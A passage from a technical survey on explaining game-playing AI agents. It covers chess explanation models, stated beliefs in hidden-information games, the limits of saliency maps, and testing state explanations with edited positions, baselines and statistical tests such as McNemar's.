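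QUEEN probably reads the board well, despite the errors in its explanations. Before it learned to write explanations, it correctly answered 99.97% of new questions about which pieces stood where, and 99% of questions about legal moves, captures and checks. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that false descriptions of patterns survive the merging step and return in the next round of training. So a model can report the position almost perfectly when asked and still misdescribe it when explaining a move.

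The team worried that QUEEN might copy Leela's preferred move and make up an explanation for it. They collected 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, and QUEEN differed from Leela's first choice in 54% of them. This is evidence against plain copying, but it doesn't show that the explanation guided the choice, because QUEEN could choose its own move from Leela's activations and then write an explanation to fit.

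The order of the text makes this a real possibility. QUEEN states its chosen move on a separate line after the prose, so the whole explanation looks like reasoning that comes before the move. But in the published example, the prose names the best move near the start, and the rest justifies a move the model has already written down.

### Stated beliefs in games with hidden information

When part of the state is hidden, an agent can state its belief as probabilities. In the poker and matrix games described earlier, decoded beliefs were mostly more accurate than stated ones. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) examines how accurate stated beliefs are when the agent seems to act on them.

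The game is a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent. Each player's Regent is the king at first. From the fourth turn, a player may secretly transfer this status to another piece, and may do so again after 15 more moves. On every turn, the model returned a move and its probabilities for which enemy piece was the Regent. The program logged every transfer, so it was possible to check afterwards which piece had actually been the Regent.

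In 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures of a piece it had given a probability above 0.5 of being the Regent, and it was right once. Joshi scored the beliefs with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the piece was the Regent, 0 if not), so lower is better. A probability of 0.8 on the wrong piece scores 0.64, whereas spreading the probability evenly over twelve pieces would score only 0.007 for that piece. Across all its captures, the model averaged 0.145, about seven times the 0.020 for an even spread. Almost all of the difference came from the confident captures.

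Pieces that a player leaves open to capture are less likely to be the Regent, so captures are an unfavourable test of the model's belief. This doesn't excuse the model, because it could see which pieces it was able to take, and a well-calibrated belief would already have allowed for valuable pieces rarely being left unprotected. Four other configurations, from two companies, showed the same pattern more weakly, each with only 8 to 24 confident captures.

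In such a capture, the model may have taken the knight because it believed, falsely, that the knight was the Regent. But taking a knight is often a good move in ordinary chess too, so the model may have chosen the capture for that reason and then assigned a high probability to the knight being the Regent. The figures show that the stated beliefs described the game poorly, but not which explanation of the capture is correct.

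Asking the model about the position separately might avoid this contamination, but Joshi found that tests on isolated positions overstated two models' performance in actual games by 28.4 and 41.2 points.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, changed the beliefs available to the agents. In their nine-player version of Werewolf, three werewolves secretly choose victims at night, and by day the surviving players discuss and vote on whom to expel. Some of the six players on the good side have special powers, such as the witch, who can poison a player. For each agent, a program outside the language models followed the game and kept a probability for every player's role, using only information that agent was allowed to have. In some games the agents saw these probabilities before acting.

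In 200 pairs of games, showing the probabilities raised the good side's win rate from 20.5% to 39.0%, and the witch made fewer mistakes with her poison. These gains may not have come from agents holding better beliefs and acting on them, because their actions matched the one the probabilities suggested only about 21% of the time, which is close to what guessing could produce. A random vote matches a single suggested target 12.5% of the time when there are eight other players to choose from, and 25% of the time when there are four.

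Giving the probabilities only to the werewolves helped the good side more than giving them only to the good side, which fits the obvious explanation even worse. Gao and colleagues therefore report an association and leave its mechanism unresolved. They also point out that the agents in the comparison games received a prompt designed around beliefs, with the beliefs removed. This prompt may have made them play worse than an ordinary one.

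The agents may have considered their own beliefs despite the low rate of agreement. The probabilities came from the outside program, and an agent that had followed the discussion could have had good reason to disagree with them. A werewolf may also be nearly certain which opponent is most dangerous but deliberately vote for someone else, because accusing that opponent would draw attention to the werewolf.

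## How can a state explanation be tested against behaviour?

Anyone who can set up positions and record an agent's replies can test a state explanation. The tester works out what the explanation implies the agent will do in positions it has not yet faced, presents those positions and compares the replies with the predictions. Unlike editing activations, this doesn't require access to the network, which many developers don't give.

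### Writing the explanation as a prediction

In the earlier example, the agent's queen on b3 captures a pawn on b7, although a bishop on c8 defends the pawn. The explanation "It took c8 to be empty" does not yet predict what the agent will do in any other position. Testing it requires a decision rule, for instance that the agent captures a pawn whenever it sees no defender. It also requires a rival explanation that fits the original move equally well, such as that the agent never checks for defenders.

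| Edit to the position | If it took c8 to be empty | If it never checks for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the bishop from c8 | Captures | Captures |
| Move a black knight from g8 to d8, where it also defends b7 | Does not capture | Captures |
| Replace the bishop with a black rook on b8, which defends b7 | Does not capture | Captures |
| Move the knight from g8 to h6, where it does not defend b7 | Captures | Captures |

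Removing the bishop, the most obvious edit, is useless here because an agent that missed the bishop should make the same move without it. The same edit would be a good test of the opposite explanation, that an agent left the pawn alone because it saw the bishop, since that agent should capture the pawn once the bishop is gone. So editing a feature should change the move if the agent saw the feature and acted on it, but not if the agent missed it.

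The last row is a control edit. It moves the same knight as the edit in the second row and changes about as much of the input, but it leaves b7 with the same defenders. If the agent stops capturing after both knight moves, it may be reacting to any change on the board.

Some agents choose moves at random according to their probabilities, so the tester has to present each position several times and compare how often the agent captures. If an agent receives only past moves, the tester can't remove a piece directly and must find a legal sequence of moves that leads to the edited position. The agent may track that sequence better or worse than the original one.

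The tester should write down the predictions and the decision rule before seeing any replies. Otherwise the tester can easily save the explanation after a failed prediction, for instance by adding that the agent dislikes capturing when a knight stands on d8.

### What saliency maps could not show

Saliency maps highlight the parts of a screen or board that matter most to an agent's output, and researchers once hoped to skip this work by using them. A common way to make one is to blur or remove one part of the input at a time and measure how much the output changes.

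In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) tried to make saliency maps specific to a single move. Their method, SARFA, removes one chess piece at a time and records the value the agent gives to every move that is legal both before and after the removal. In one example, the chess engine Stockfish moves a White bishop to b6, where it traps Black's queen and rook. The map should highlight White's knight on a4, which protects the bishop, but not White's queen, because removing that queen makes every move worse by a similar amount.

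Let P(s, â) be the share of the move â after a softmax over the values of all the moves in position s, and let s′ be the position without the piece. SARFA computes

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much removing the piece shifts the values of the other moves relative to one another. S is the piece's saliency. It is high only if the removal lowers the chosen move's value in particular and leaves the balance among the other moves unchanged. The following example uses invented values for three moves.

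| Piece removed | Values of Bb6, Bb4 and a third move | Δp | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | – | – | – |
| White's knight | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| White's queen | 0, −1, −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Black's pawn on c6 | 2, 3, 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Puri and colleagues regard the pawn as irrelevant to Bb6, because removing it only improves another move, Bb4. K is meant to lower the pawn's score for this reason, though in this invented case it lowers it only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55. But with the pawn gone, Bb4 is worth more than Bb6, so an agent that plays the most valuable move would switch to Bb4. The pawn is therefore part of the reason the agent chose Bb6 over Bb4. Whether it belongs in the explanation depends on whether the question is what makes Bb6 good or why the agent preferred it to Bb4.

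The team evaluated its maps mainly by comparing them with human judgements. Three experts marked the important pieces in each of 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their choices better than earlier methods' maps did. This is evidence that the maps are plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but it is little evidence of what Stockfish would do on an edited board.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed what other researchers had concluded from saliency maps of game-playing agents. In 11 of 90 papers, they found 46 claims that used such maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted areas to show what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed what it had learned. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence, which for one of them was more saliency maps from further runs of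 the game.

One of the claims, a state explanation, was that the map showed the agent had noticed a diver, mistaken it for an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could prove this false. They propose that such claims follow a fixed form, stating the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned to represent and the behaviour that should result. The diver claim might then be that the agent treats divers and enemies alike, so it should shoot equally often at a diver and at an enemy when the tester puts either in the same place.

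Their own example comes from Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. People often say that trained agents aim for a "tunnel" through the bricks, and in one frame the saliency map highlighted the area around a tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. The team reflected the bricks from left to right, and then reflected the ball and paddle as well. The pattern around the tunnel did not persist after either change, so neither the tunnel's presence nor its position relative to the ball and paddle can explain the original highlighting.

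This is good evidence against reading the map as "the agent sees a tunnel". It is weaker evidence against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels, because it comes from comparing two maps. An agent could send the ball into the reflected tunnel while the map there stayed dark. A test of behaviour would compare how often the ball enters the tunnel in its new place with how often it hits the same columns when they have no tunnel, since some balls would go there anyway.

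Maps can still suggest which features to edit, which is roughly the role Atrey and colleagues give them. In a survey of papers up to 2024, Saulières notes that methods for finding state changes that would alter the action are still under-represented in research on explaining such agents.

### Baselines and unfamiliar positions

A correct prediction supports an explanation only if it would have been hard to make without the explanation. A pawn that nothing defends is usually worth capturing, so a reader who knows nothing about the agent will often guess the capture. The fair comparison is with predictions made by the same reader, or the same prediction program, from the same edited board without the explanation. The masked-move tests of chess explanations needed a board-only condition for the same reason.

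The explanation's predictions should also be compared with those of two simple rules. One predicts that the agent will repeat its original move whatever the edit, which works well when many of the edits are controls. The other predicts the agent's most common move, and would have revealed Llama's preference for the letter A in matrix games.

Positions close to those the agent met in training do little to distinguish between explanations, because memory, habit and a correct reading of the board all tend to produce the same move there. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained Pac-Man agents on text mazes. One version cleared 77 of 96 games on mazes that were held out of training but had the same size and difficulty. It cleared none of 96 on larger mazes with a different layout and more pellets. An explanation tested only on the smaller mazes might have seemed to describe how the agent navigates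 in general. Wang and colleagues also note that a new random seed on the same map does not count as a new layout, because it changes only how the game unfolds.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester makes 200 edited positions. One predictor sees each board along with the explanation and its decision rule, while a second predictor, the baseline, sees only the board. Both predict the agent's move before the agent replies.

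| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation right | 85 | 45 | 130 |
| Explanation wrong | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The explanation predicts 65% of the moves and the baseline 55%. Because both face the same positions, the appropriate comparison is McNemar's test, which uses only the 70 positions where exactly one of them was right. If neither were the better predictor, each of those positions would be like a coin toss, and a split of about 35 to 35 would be typical. The test statistic is

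χ² = (45 − 25)² / (45 + 25) = 400 / 70 ≈ 5.7

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. A split at least this uneven would occur about one time in fifty by chance.

The result suggests that knowing the explanation helps to predict the agent's moves in positions like these. The estimated gain is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 18. The explanation still failed in 70 positions, so it can hardly be a complete account of how the agent chooses.

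Nor does the p-value show that the explanation helped for the right reason. Suppose that half of the edits changed the named feature and the other half were controls. The totals above are compatible with this breakdown:

| Kind of edit | Explanation right | Baseline right | Only explanation right | Only baseline right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named feature changed (100) | 40 | 45 | 10 | 15 |
| Control (100) | 90 | 65 | 35 | 10 |

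The explanation now does worse than the baseline on the edits that test it. Its whole advantage comes from the control edits, where the correct prediction is usually that the agent will repeat its move. A reader told only that this agent rarely changes its move could have predicted those results just as well. The tester should therefore report the two kinds of edit separately.

The calculation also treats the 200 positions as independent. If the tester made ten edits to each of 20 original positions, edits to the same original may succeed or fail together. At the extreme, if all ten always gave the same result, the evidence would amount to 20 positions, and the statistic would fall to 0.57, with a p-value of about 0.45. Wang and colleagues make the same point about their 96 games, which came from only eight mazes.

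When the two predictors rarely disagree, the formula is unreliable and an exact test is better. Wang and colleagues used an exact test to compare two versions of an agent on 64 matched games. The later version did better in five games and worse in 14, which gave an exact p-value of 0.064. The formula would have given about 0.04, below the usual threshold of 0.05. In the invented example, with 70 disagreements, both methods give about 0.02.

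### When an edit misleads

Suppose that a bishop on c8 and a knight on d8 both defend the pawn on b7, and that the agent sees both and leaves the pawn alone. Removing either piece by itself doesn't change the agent's move, because the other still defends the pawn. A tester who edits one piece at a time would therefore conclude that neither defender matters, and a saliency map that removes single pieces would miss their effect for the same reason. Only removing both pieces reveals that the agent's move depends on whether the pawn is defended.

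Features can also interact, so that the effect of one depends on another. Wang and colleagues give an example from the program that carried out their Pac-Man agent's chosen routes, although they changed parts of the program and not features of the maze. They made the program's safety checks stricter, made it stick to a chosen route, or did both, and played 64 games without spare lives under each arrangement.

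| | Route recalculated after each move | Program sticks to the route |
|---|---|---|
| Basic checks | 7 games cleared | 9 games cleared |
| Improved checks | 18 games cleared | 27 games cleared |

Sticking to the route added two wins under the basic checks and nine under the improved ones, so its effect depended on which checks were used. Testing a state explanation that names two features requires the same four-way comparison. Ten features would require 1,024 combinations, so in practice the tester has to choose those on which the rival explanations disagree.

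An edit may also change more than the tester intended. Atrey and colleagues call such interventions "fat-hand", and distinguish them from distortions, which change the pixels but not the game, and from edits that change the game but preserve the concept in question. Moving a knight from g8 to d8 adds a defender to b7, but the knight also stops guarding e7, f6 and h6. If the agent then declines to capture, it may have found a better move on one of those squares. The rook on b8 defends b7 while the knight stays on g8, so if the agent declines in both positions, the added defender is the more likely cause.

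Finally, some edits create positions that can't occur. If a black pawn shields Black's king from a white rook and it is White's turn, removing the pawn leaves Black in check on White's move, which the rules of chess forbid. Blurring part of a video game's screen produces an image that the game could never draw. The agent's response to such an input may be weak evidence of how it plays, for the same reason that pushing activations far outside their usual range can mislead. Atrey and colleagues avoid impossible images by changing the game's internal state and having the game draw the new screen. This guarantees a consistent picture, but the position may still be unreachable in play, so the tester also needs to check for that.

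### Giving the agent the true state

Editing the position shows which features a move depends on. To test whether a misreading caused a bad move, a tester can keep the position the same, replace the agent's interpretation z with the true state, and let the memory and decision rule run as before. If the agent now makes a better move, the misreading contributed to the bad one. If it repeats the bad move, the fault probably lies in a later step, unless the decision rule takes what it needs directly from the observation.

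Testing a state explanation against behaviour works best when the agent has separate parts, as the Pac-Man agent does. Wang and colleagues examined 431 positions from four complete games. In each, a safety check written in ordinary code tested the possible moves and rejected any that might run into a ghost. In 292 positions it rejected every move it tested. An observer might conclude that the program represented Pac-Man as surrounded.

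The team then replaced parts of the program's information with the truth.

| Information replaced | Positions in which the check rejected every move |
|---|---|
| None | 292 |
| Directions in which the ghosts were heading | 92 |
| Exact pixel positions of the ghosts | 292 |
| Both | 93 |

In 200 of the 292 positions, the check rejected the moves because it lacked the direction of an active ghost. It rejects any move when such a direction is missing, even if the ghost is distant. The explanation "it saw danger on every side" is therefore wrong for those positions.

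The result concerns the safety check, not the route the language model would have chosen or how the game would have gone. Wang and colleagues state that their replacements cover only "local states or short windows", and they leave controlled comparisons over full games to future work. They did run a small trial that added motion estimates to the model's prompt. With spare lives, the agent cleared three of four games with the estimates and four of four without them. With no spare lives, it cleared none either way. Eight pairs of games are far too few to show harm, but the trial gives no sign that the change in the safety check would lead to more wins.

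Their analysis of 24 deaths shows that correcting a misreading might not have saved the agent. The check judged the fatal move safe in ten cases when it used the agent's own information, but in none when it used the true state. A misreading therefore explains why the check let those ten moves through. But in 16 of the 24 positions, every available move led to immediate death, so even a perfect reading at that moment would have come too late. Any mistake that mattered in those games must have come earlier.

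### Replacing several parts at once

*Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The team asked models to write programs that play 16 browser games without further help. One part of each program reads the screen, a second turns the reading into useful facts, such as where the nearest obstacle is, and a third chooses the moves. Normally the benchmark supplies correct versions of the first two parts and scores only the third. For two models, the team used the models' own versions of those two parts instead.

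| Model | Score with correct state | Score with the model's own reading | Games in which the score fell by more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.255 | 0.013 | 13 of 16 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.600 | 0.052 | 14 of 16 |

(In each game, 0 is the worst average score among the models tested and 1 is the best.)

The part that chose the moves stayed the same, so the collapse must come from what it received. But the swap changed two parts together, and a program can fail for reasons other than a wrong reading of the game. In Doodle Jump, a jumping game, GLM-4.6V's code for reading the screen was 85% accurate, but it returned nothing on some frames, such as game-over screens. The next part then crashed and scored zero. "It jumped because it took the platform to be nearer" would be the wrong kind of explanation for this failure, because the program had stopped running.

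The benchmark's most striking result is from Knife Hit, where accuracy was 74% for reading the screen but only 3% for the facts worked out from those readings. Tong and colleagues conclude that working out the facts amplifies errors in reading the screen. This is plausible, because one fact may depend on several readings. If a fact needs four independent readings and each is right 74% of the time, all four will be right only about 30% of the time (0.74⁴ ≈ 0.30). For this effect alone to reduce accuracy to 3%, each fact would have to depend on about twelve readings.

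The paper also gives two incompatible accounts of how it scored the second part, which received the true state in one and the model's own reading in the other. If it received the true state, errors in reading the screen can't have caused the 3%, so the code for working out the facts was bad. Scoring that code on both inputs would show how much of the failure comes from each source.

Asking the model for its reasoning and classifying the mistakes takes much less work. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) did this for multiple-choice questions about games and other tasks. It classed 71% of the errors it analysed from Gemini 3.1 Pro on games as misreadings of the visual state. Gemini itself sorted the errors into categories, and people reviewed 100 of the assignments across five subject areas. The figure describes errors in the model's stated reasoning, which may not be what produced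 its answer. Researchers could test whether misreading caused most of the errors by adding a correct written description of the scene to the same questions. If it did, most of the errors should disappear.

The same approach suits the language model that walked into a wall in a grid world. A tester could add a sentence to its map saying that the cell to the left is a wall, then compare the result with that of adding a true sentence of similar length about a cell that doesn't matter. If the model stopped going left only after the sentence about the wall, that would support the explanation that it had misread the cell, although the sentence might also have drawn its attention to a wall it had already registered. If it went left as often as before, the correct fact would not have been enough to prevent the mistake, and the tester would have reason to look at the decision rule instead.
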